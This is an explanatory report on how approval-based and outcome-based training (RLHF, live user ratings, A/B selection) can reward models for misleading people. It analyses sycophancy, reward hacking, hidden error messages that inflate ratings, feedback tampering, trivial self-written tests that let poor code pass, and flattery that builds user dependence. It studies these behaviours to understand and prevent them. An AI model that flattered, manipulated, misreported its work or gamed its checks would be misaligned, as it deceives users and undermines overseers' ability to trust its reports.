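The research organisation Ought wanted AI developers to rely less on outcomes. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, designers break a task into steps that people can understand and supervise each step. At the other, training adjusts the whole system to improve a final result, regardless of the steps in between. The James Webb Space Telescope illustrates the case for process. Astronomers had grounds to expect it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, even though they had not seen a long series of similar telescopes succeed.

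Stuhlmüller and Byun's case has two parts. First, for many important tasks, such as forecasting what a vaccine will do over thirty years, nobody can collect the outcomes in time. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. Second, any practical measure of success is a proxy that doesn't fully separate things that are good from things that seem good, and a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the job. They concede that the history of computer vision and language processing counts against their case, because systems trained end to end replaced the more structured ones.

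Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on school maths. They trained one model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people, and another by reinforcement, keeping its own solutions whenever the final answer was right. The models got similar shares of final answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among problems with correct answers, the first model's reasoning contained an error 11.4% of the time and the second's 19.8%. The second model once wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right total. The researchers warn that these reasoning figures are noisy. They also expect maths to understate the problem, because bad steps in a calculation usually lead to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may improve the satisfaction score.

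RLHF is hard to place on this spectrum. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a system that advises a business. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, while the outcome-based version learns from the company's returns. RLHF resembles the process-based version because raters judge replies before the consequences occur. But raters usually judge a finished reply, not the steps that led to it, and Stuhlmüller and Byun class a search engine that learns from users' ratings of its results as outcome-based.

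The distinction between process and outcome is about which part of the work is scored, while the distinction between approval and outcome is about whether the consequences have happened yet. A maths checker supervises the outcome in Stuhlmüller and Byun's sense, because it checks only the final answer. But it doesn't give an outcome reward like the one in the headache example, because nobody has used the answer yet.

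Neither boundary is perfectly sharp. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who rates an individual step may be judging where the step is likely to lead. Christiano's raters look ahead as far as they can by design, while the training gives no credit for anything that happens after their judgement.

### A rating is also an event

Someone who clicks to choose one reply over another is giving an opinion about text, but the training algorithm treats the click as a result to maximise. A click and a blood test have the same effect on training if they produce the same number. In that respect, every approval reward is an outcome reward in which the outcome is a person's approval.

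Christiano accepted this implication in a comment under the 2023 post. He wrote that models trained with RLHF will likely try to produce outputs that people rate highly, including outputs that drive people insane if that earns a good rating. This claim is about what the training favours when a model can produce such outputs, and current chatbots are far from that extreme.

In ordinary approval training, a person judges the action the system takes. An action that interferes with the judging, for instance by altering the form on which the person enters the score, can therefore raise its own reward. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes asking for feedback on a separately sampled action instead. The system might still alter the form, but the inflated score would go to the action being judged, so training would not systematically favour the alteration.

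This works less well for persuasive text, because a rater has to read a reply to judge it, and reading is how the reply has its effect. Sampling a different reply for judgement only changes which reply persuades the rater.

Standard RLHF also distances the model from the rater by having a reward model score replies during training. The reward model can't feel guilty or flattered, so a reply can't influence it as it would a person. If annotators favored replies that used guilt or flattery, however, the reward model has learned to score such replies highly. Training can therefore exploit human weaknesses that show up in the old comparisons, but it gets no information about new ones until people rate new replies.

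A reward is more than approval if it would change when later events differed, even though the reply and the person's first reaction stayed the same. If the patient gets worse and the score would have been the same otherwise, the reward is approval. A thumbs-up given seconds after reading fails this test, but a rating at the end of the month at least partly passes, because by then the patient has a month of headaches to compare with what the chatbot said.

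The same test helps with the messages people send after a model replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a user's next message as a training signal, comparing the model's original behaviour with what it would have done had it already seen that message. Some messages give an opinion about the text, such as "Too long", while others report an outcome, such as "I tried that and the program still crashes". A training method that doesn't distinguish them mixes approval with outcomes. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and suggests that future systems could learn from what people do, such as returning a purchase or repeating a request.

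### Seven kinds of training

The table below applies the four questions to seven common cases. The classification is original to this report, and researchers could reasonably place some cases differently.

| Training | Does it score the current model's outputs? | Output or later event? | Who or what reacts? | How far credit reaches | Real-world reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with annotators | Yes, through a reward model | Output | Annotators, whose choices the reward model predicts | End of the reply | No |
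| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | Output | Annotators, before training began | End of the reply | No |
| Training on thumbs up | Depends on the system | Mostly the output | Users | Usually the end of the reply | Borderline |
| Maths with checked answers | Yes | Output | A checking program | End of the solution | No |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | Yes | Later event: the code runs and passes tests, or doesn't | A computer that the developers set up | End of the task | No |
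| Coding assistant trained on live use | Yes | Later event: how the user responds to the work | Users and their own software projects | The user's response, often within an hour | Yes |
| Advertising text trained on past clicks | Yes, through a reward model | Later event, but predicted from older adverts | People who saw those adverts | One click | Partly |

A later event isn't enough, as the sandbox case shows. Silver and Sutton would call a reward based on the consequences of running code grounded, but those consequences stay inside a computer that exists for the training. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues observe that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. This is one reason their company, Cursor, also trains its coding assistant on the reactions of real users.

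Such training can combine several kinds of evidence. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from whatever follows each action, such as a user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. In the table, this system would belong with the sandbox agents if it ran in a test environment, and with the live coding assistant if it ran on somebody's own computer.

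Advertising text is a mixed case for another reason. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) place their method between RLHF and training with verifiable rewards. The clicks came from real Facebook users, but they were on older adverts. During training, the new text was scored only on predicted clicks.

### Where RLHF falls

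Provisionally, RLHF with paid annotators counts as reinforcement learning but not as real-world reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on a prediction of what the annotators would think, and nothing that happens to a user can change that reward during the training run. DPO on a fixed dataset is even further from real-world reinforcement learning because it doesn't score the model's own attempts.

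Whether training on thumbs-up ratings counts as real-world reinforcement learning depends on how developers collect and use the ratings. Users are outside the training set-up, and the model's replies help cause their ratings. If developers keep collecting ratings of the current model and training on them, the process meets the definition, although its reward is mostly approval. If they fit a predictor to old ratings once and then train against it, they are doing ordinary RLHF with unpaid raters. Real products can fall in between. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots whose developers explored several user signals and kept two. They use models that predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation to select training data. They write that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open research question. OpenAI's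 April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, came closer to continued training on live ratings.

RLHF becomes real-world reinforcement learning when the ratings come late enough to reflect what happened, or when the reward depends on what users do with the output. The feedback then comes from the people affected by the results.

A sceptic can object that this line depends on who employs the rater. Someone might rate chatbot replies for a data company on Monday and use the same chatbot at home on Tuesday, and the same flattering sentence would earn the same click on both days. It seems arbitrary to call Tuesday's click an event in the world and Monday's a part of the training set-up, when the annotator's brain is just as real and as open to flattery on Monday.

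The line does affect what a model can learn from training. On Monday, the annotator moves on to the next pair of replies, written for somebody else. On Tuesday, the person may act on the reply, and the results can affect later ratings. They may also return to the chatbot more dependent on it or more trusting. If training credits earlier replies for those later visits, it can reward the replies that made the person more dependent or trusting.

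But the objection is right that misleading people starts to earn reward as soon as a reply can sway the judgement that decides its reward, and this is already true with a paid annotator. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant learned to be more truthful from outcomes that a language model had made up, because the assistant's sales talk couldn't influence those outcomes. A patient's report at the end of a month is about as real-world as a reward can be, but a chatbot that talks to the patient every day could influence what the patient writes.

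## How does rewarding approval push a model towards misleading people?

In the headache example, approval was a reply's actual benefit plus the rater's error. A model trained for approval can therefore earn more reward by writing replies that are more useful or replies that raters overrate more. Which happens depends largely on the kinds of mistakes raters make.

### From a shared mistake to a habit

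Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The wall is far too narrow to see from that distance, and the chatbot could plainly say so, or it could try to be agreeable by complimenting the question and falsely claiming that the wall's length makes it stand out.

Some annotators who compare these replies will misread one or click the wrong button. These slips are as likely to help one reply as the other, so they add noise to the result without reversing it. But many people have heard that the wall is visible from the Moon, and a hurried annotator who believes this will tend to pick the reply that agrees. These mistakes all help the false reply, so collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

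If annotators pick the agreeable reply over the correct one 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score one point higher. For example, the correct reply might score 1, the agreeable one 2, and everything else, such as evasive or rambling replies, 0. The developers trained the reward model to match annotators' preferences, and these scores do.

The error can also spread to questions that have nothing to do with the Great Wall. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that a comparison shows which reply is better but not why, so a reward model also rewards irrelevant features that accompany good replies. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists length, bullet points and a confident tone among these features. If annotators prefer agreeable replies on enough prompts, agreement itself starts to raise the score,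 even on questions that no annotator found confusing. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists the resulting sycophancy among the ways models learn to raise the reward model's score instead of doing the task.

Suppose the starting model gives the correct reply 70% of the time, the agreeable one 5% and something else 25%. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. With β at 0.5, the multiplication gives 0.70 × e² ≈ 5.17 for the correct reply, 0.05 × e⁴ ≈ 2.73 for the agreeable one and 0.25 for the rest. Dividing each of these by their total, 8.15, gives the new probabilities.

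| Penalty strength β | Correct | Agreeable, wrong | Others | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 75.4% | 14.6% | 9.9% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 63.4% | 33.5% | 3.1% | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 20.4% | 79.5% | 0.1% | 1.79 |

With β at 1, training makes the correct reply more common, mostly at the expense of the evasive ones. As the penalty weakens, the wrong reply rises to about a third of all replies and then to about 80%. Once the average score passes 1, the correct reply scores below average, so further training makes it rarer. A developer who watched only the average score would see steady improvement all the way down the table.

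Training also exaggerates the annotators' preference. If the correct and agreeable replies had started out equally likely, training with β at 1 would have reproduced the annotators' split of 73 to 27, while lowering β to 0.25 would have widened it to 98 to 2.

The annotators in this example believed the myth before training began. Training exploited that error of judgement and didn't change anyone's mind.

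### What training can exploit

The Great Wall example uses a fixed reward model. Training can exploit any flaw in that model, including errors it learned from the annotators and errors of its own, such as the high score for "The the the the" that Karpathy described.

If people rate new replies from the current model, training can also reward the model for misleading them about the replies they are rating. For example, a coding assistant might write that all the tests passed when it never ran two of them. A rater who believes this still wants working code, but wrongly thinks the assistant has delivered it.

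A model can also change what a person believes about the world or wants from the chatbot. A companion chatbot might gradually convince a lonely user that their friends don't understand them. The user may then give the chatbot a high rating that is correct by their new standards. Such a rating is harder to describe as an error, because the chatbot has changed the standards behind it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing alignment methods assume people's preferences don't change, and that this can implicitly reward systems for influencing preferences in ways people may not want. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. All eight either leave some incentive for undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use.

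### Over-optimising a fixed reward model

Developers had often seen a model's true performance get worse when they optimised its reward too hard, but measuring the effect carefully would have taken many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained other reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of these smaller reward models and checked how the gold model scored the results.

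The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

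where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, *a* measures how much optimisation helps at first and *b* how quickly exploitation eats into the gain. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held. The correct reply about the Great Wall follows a similar curve, peaking at about 76% when β is near 1.2.

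Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. In these experiments, the widely used divergence penalty worked like stopping training early, and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

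Random errors alone probably can't explain the fall. Suppose the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise. Picking the highest scorers would then partly select for noise, so the gold score would still rise, but more slowly than the smaller model's score. Since the gold score fell, either the noise was worse behaved than this assumes, or the reward models had errors that optimisation could exploit.

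Later work has found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for reply length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that over-optimisation persists across training methods and model sizes.

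More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Both their theory and their experiments suggest that the achievable improvement in the gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Letting *K* grow faster than log *M* risks over-optimisation. Taken at face value, the formula says that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable improvement by only about 40%.

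All these experiments treat some model's ratings as the truth. They measure how far training drifts from what that model would rate highly, so they can't detect whether the ratings reward the wrong thing. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model could predict the annotators in the Great Wall example perfectly, and it would still give the agreeable reply a score of 2.

### Raters who see only part of the work

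People can also misjudge a reply because they can't see what it is based on. Someone who gives ChatGPT's answer a thumbs-up may never have seen the web pages it draws on. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened.

In their model, a rater sees some evidence, such as a log file, forms a belief about what the system did, and judges it by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then learns how good the system's behaviour looks. Write *J* for how good a policy really is on average and *J* with the subscript "obs" for how good it looks to the rater. The two are related by

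$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

where the second term on the right is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy's behaviour and the third is the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. It is the same rater's error as in the headache example, split into its two directions.

If training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy has a higher *J*-obs and a lower *J* than one that is truly best but doesn't look it. By the equation, raters must therefore overestimate the trained policy more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when raters overestimate the trained policy more than the truly best one and it looks better as a result. They call it *overjustification* when raters underestimate the trained policy less, but it performs worse because it spends effort on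 making an impression. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if the same situation always produces the same evidence.

Their example is an assistant that installs software. It has already installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point to the user, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes hidden failures. The rater sees only the log, where a success always appears, but a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after installing the driver.

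Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely. An open failure leaves the user with −4 points, and a hidden one leaves −5. No attempt leaves 1, so the rater values the hidden failure at the average of −5 and 1, which is −2.

| What the assistant does | Real average value | How it looks to the rater |
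|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

So RLHF picks the policy that hides errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. A more suspicious rater would prevent this, but would have to be more than 83% sure that something had failed when the log showed no errors.

A rater who is too suspicious also causes problems. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The assistant should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater values at −4.4. The rater correctly values an open attempt at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the visible failure at least shows that it isn't hiding anything. This problem is called overjustification. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's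 authors, gives a household example in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house can sweep the dirt under the couch, or can keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it while they are trying to watch television.

The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and a rater who calculates expected values, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. Raters' judgements would match the policy's true quality if they knew exactly how it behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but then they would have little need to watch it.

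Training can account for what raters couldn't see. Building the rater's beliefs into the reward model led to the behaviour that was actually best in three of four small tests where ordinary RLHF had failed. The exception was the installation example with even odds. A success in that example looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so how much the user values each case can't be worked out from any number of ratings.

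*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) traces part of the problem to giving the reward model a full record of events when the rater saw only some of it. It suggests training the reward model on just what the rater saw. But giving raters the full record wouldn't be enough either. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that evaluators may lack the time or capacity to assess everything an agent did, and a rater who reads only the last page of a long log is in the same position as one who never got the rest. Liang and colleagues extend the argument to raters who are uncertain about the future, as their simulated shoppers were when they rated the assistant straight after the chat.

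### Tracing the path from a reply to its reward

An assistant can leave a rater with a false belief about a log without changing anything else about that person. Causal influence diagrams, used in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), help to show when training also rewards changing people. Each diagram has boxes for the system's decision, its reward and everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects.

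The main example is a recommender system that chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect what the user clicks on, and they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. If the system is rewarded for clicks, its choice of posts can therefore affect its reward by changing the user's opinions. For instance, posts that stir up strong emotions may make the user's clicks easier to predict, and so easier to get.

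Everitt and colleagues say that such a system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinions. To test for this, they suppose that the system could choose its effect on those opinions separately from all its other effects. The incentive exists if that choice would change the system's expected reward, whichever optimal policy it follows. They proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. A path doesn't guarantee the incentive, and without a path a system can still change people's opinions as a side effect.

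They also suggest fixing the recommender by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. The posts might still change the user's opinions, but the change would no longer affect the reward.

Standard RLHF already has something close to this remedy. Its reward comes from a reward model, so during training there is no control incentive on any user's beliefs. But the remedy works only if the predictions don't include the effects of persuasion. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting clicks on each post as if the user had seen no other posts. In RLHF, if the agreeable reply convinces an annotator who had no opinion about the Great Wall, their vote reflects the persuasion and the reward model learns to reward it.

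When new ratings are collected, a model can also raise its later rewards by influencing the feedback. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram of reward modelling in which a system's actions affect the feedback used to train the reward model, which then sets the system's later rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls interference with this process feedback tampering. It illustrates tampering with a small grid world where an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake, but the agent can also change the reward settings itself. The best policy for an ordinary reward maximiser is to set rewards for both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. A chatbot that taught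 its raters to expect flattery would be doing something similar, but less directly.

A path like this matters only if training credits an action with the later rewards it leads to, which standard RLHF doesn't do and training on whole conversations can. These differences decide what each set-up rewards:

| Training set-up | Exploiting a fixed reward model | Misleading a live rater about the reply | Changing what a person believes or wants |
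|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on comparisons collected once | Yes | No | Only by repeating persuasion that worked on the annotators |
| RLHF with new comparisons each round | Yes | Yes, through the next reward model | Only if the change comes before the annotator's choice |
| Live user ratings, each credited to one reply | Only if a model predicts the ratings | Yes | Only if the change comes before the rating |
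| Live rewards for whole conversations or return visits | Only if a model predicts the rewards | Yes | Yes |

The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. One sentence in one reply may shift a user's opinions too little for training to pick up the effect among everything else that affects ratings. Drawing the right arrows also requires knowing what influences what, which is easier to work out for a reward formula than for a person's opinions.

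### Does the model have to want approval?

Turner, whose forum post about AI risk started the 2024 dispute over RLHF, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" without becoming the agent's goal. On this view, a chatbot rewarded for approval doesn't necessarily want high ratings or plan how to get them. For example, a robot rewarded for picking up rubbish learns routines for recognising rubbish, approaching it and putting it away. Training doesn't guarantee that the robot cares about the reward, or would prefer a hacked reward counter to a clean floor.

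Turner's point is a good reason not to infer a model's goals from its reward function. But a model that habitually goes along with false assumptions misleads users whether or not anything in it represents their approval. In the Great Wall example, training made the agreeable reply more common because it scored above average, and the calculation would be the same for a model that contained no information about raters.

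The definition of deceptive inflation also doesn't mention goals. Emmons tells Filan that he and his co-authors deliberately made no claims about an agent's internal processes, so the agent needn't be able to model what the human believes. It is enough that trial and error led to behaviour that earns more reward by giving people worse beliefs. Everitt and colleagues likewise call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction" in their 2019 paper. Developers often freeze a model's parameters after training, and the model then receives no reward. Everitt and colleagues argue that it still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so the incentives can still help predict what it does.

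The objection is stronger against predictions about behaviour that the model never tried in training. A control incentive means that some behaviour would increase the reward, but training may not find that behaviour. If the probability of the agreeable reply had started at one in a million instead of 5%, training with β at 0.25 would have raised it only to about one in 13,000. A model with a habit of agreeing would probably agree in new situations that resemble the old ones, whereas a model that pursued approval as a goal could work out a new way to fool a rater the first time it had the chance.

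Turner's argument doesn't rule out that second kind of model. A language model is trained on text about rewards, raters and persuasion before its reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes writes a reply by first predicting what the rater would like to hear, and those replies score well, training will make that method more likely, along with the replies themselves.

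## Can training that scores one reply at a time reward long-term influence?

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan, asks three more questions about it and rates every reply out of 5. If the chatbot answers plainly throughout, each reply gets a 4. If it opens by saying that few people could have come up with such a plan, the first rating drops to 3.9, because the person wanted criticism. But the compliment makes the person more trusting, which raises each of the three later ratings to 4.3.

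| | First rating | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opening | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Flattering opening | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 16.8 |

Standard RLHF is myopic training, which means that it credits each reply only with its own reward. It compares 3.9 with 4.0 and makes the flattering opening less common. Training that credits the opening with the whole conversation compares 16.8 with 16.0 and makes it more common. With a discount factor γ, the flattering opening gains

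$$-0.1 + 0.3\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3)$$

which is positive once γ passes about 0.25. Even crediting the opening with just one later rating would be enough, since 0.3 outweighs 0.1.

Myopic training therefore seems to remove any reward for influencing a person over time. But this protection holds only if nothing else in the development process responds to the later ratings.

### Hidden incentives

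Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when an algorithm changes its own future inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like. This change is the "shift" in the title.

They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, a recommender that has to predict clicks would do better if its least predictable readers left, so an incentive to drive them away is present. A training method that never connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's readership hides this incentive. A method that does connect them may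 still produce a recommender that doesn't pursue the incentive, perhaps because learning which articles drive people away is too hard.

In the business-plan example, the incentive to flatter is present if the ratings come from a live conversation, and myopic training hides it. In another common set-up, the incentive is absent. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used form of RLHF that cuts recorded conversations into separate exercises. The model might write the second reply and get a score for it, but the third exercise continues from the recorded conversation, so nothing the model wrote earlier can affect the person in later exercises.

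Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", which are environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

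The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round and one point less in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its reward in the current round, so the intended behaviour is to defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

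Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. These populations often failed. A defector among cooperators gets its extra half point once, but from the next round on, each defection follows another and earns −0.5, while the cooperators earn 0. The selection step therefore tends to keep cooperators, even though each learner's own updates still don't account for future rewards. Populations failed more often when selection was more frequent and when they were larger, because a larger population was more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner.

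Some populations failed even with selection after every round, so selection over longer periods can't fully explain the failures. Another possible explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its cooperation coincides with a good reward that the current move didn't cause. To check this, the researchers tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, without selection among learners. It failed in 10 of 30 runs, but only when they gave it a specially chosen starting state and first memory.

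Chatbot training could plausibly make the same mistake. Suppose a company pools ratings from two versions of its chatbot, one that flatters in every reply and one that never does. If the effects in the business-plan example add up, the flattering version's ratings settle at 4.8, which is 4 minus 0.1 for the current compliment plus 0.3 for each of the previous three. A reward model trained on single replies, without the earlier conversation, would learn to score a reply 0.8 points higher for containing a compliment, although each compliment lowers the rating of the reply it appears in. Adding the earlier conversation to the reward model's input would help, because it could then compare plain and flattering replies to people who had already heard the same compliments.

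### Context swapping and the news site

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it no longer looks better than its rivals. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

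It didn't work in a more lifelike experiment. The researchers simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Putting an article at the top for one type of reader always made that type more interested in its topic, and readers became more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks and choose the top article.

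Adding population-based training, with 20 learners, made the predictions more accurate and the learning faster. It also made the readership and its interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, but population-based training increased it. Among equally accurate learners, population-based training was associated with larger changes above 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the drift.

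Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the news site developed different readerships, so what a learner had picked up on one copy could be wrong for the next. Real users also differ and change, which makes the news site the more worrying precedent.

### Keeping the version that people come back to

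Companies also select among models. A developer might train five versions of a chatbot with myopic RLHF, give each to a different group of users for a month, and keep the version whose users return most often. None of the training runs would reward retention. But if one version happens to make people more dependent on it, and dependent people return more often, the developer will keep that version and build the next five from it.

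The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* makes a similar argument about A/B tests, in which a company compares versions on separate groups of users. It argues that releasing an update only if it improves retention is something like a step of reinforcement learning on retention. This is an argument by analogy, not a finding about any chatbot.

The analogy is weakened by the imaginary company having only five versions and a month between selections, because selection in the unit tests did the most damage with large populations and short intervals. Choosing one of five versions conveys at most 2.3 bits of information, so a year of monthly choices conveys about 28, which is far too little to develop a subtle manipulation strategy from scratch. However, a single bit is enough to choose between a candid version and a flattering one if ordinary training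 has already produced both. Developers also study the results and deliberately build more of what worked, which could make their selection much more effective than random adjustments.

The equivalent of context swapping here is to move users between versions every day. If one version made people dependent, the benefit would then spread across all the versions. But the company could no longer tell which version people return to for good reasons.

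User tests influence what companies release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, positive ratings in A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to launch its April 2025 ChatGPT update, although some testers had found the model slightly "off". Because those were ratings, the episode provides little evidence about selection for retention. Outside chatbots, companies openly reward retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes Pinterest recommender rewards for deeper sessions and for people using the site in ways that go beyond their established interests. These rewards improved engagement and retention measures in A/B tests, and Pinterest deployed them. Rewarding new uses encourages the recommender to change what people do on the site, which could mean helping them find a new hobby or just getting them to spend more time there.

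### Approval that looks ahead

Myopic training also discourages some good behaviour. If the chatbot responds to the business plan by asking "Who are your customers?", that reply may get a poor rating on its own but improve the rest of the conversation. Like the compliment, it sacrifices a higher rating now for higher ratings later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the useful question without rewarding the compliment. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its own reward plus everything that follows, while MONA uses only two immediate terms:

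$$\max_{a_i}\; r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here *r* with the superscript *I* is the immediate reward, and the superscript *A* marks approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. An overseer can see why asking about customers is useful and approve it straight away. The overseer will approve the compliment only if they also think it is a good idea.

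Farquhar and colleagues used the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. So MONA doesn't reward an action for setting up a later opportunity to cheat, but it can still reward misleading the overseer about the action being judged.

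They tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model got less of the same reward during training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

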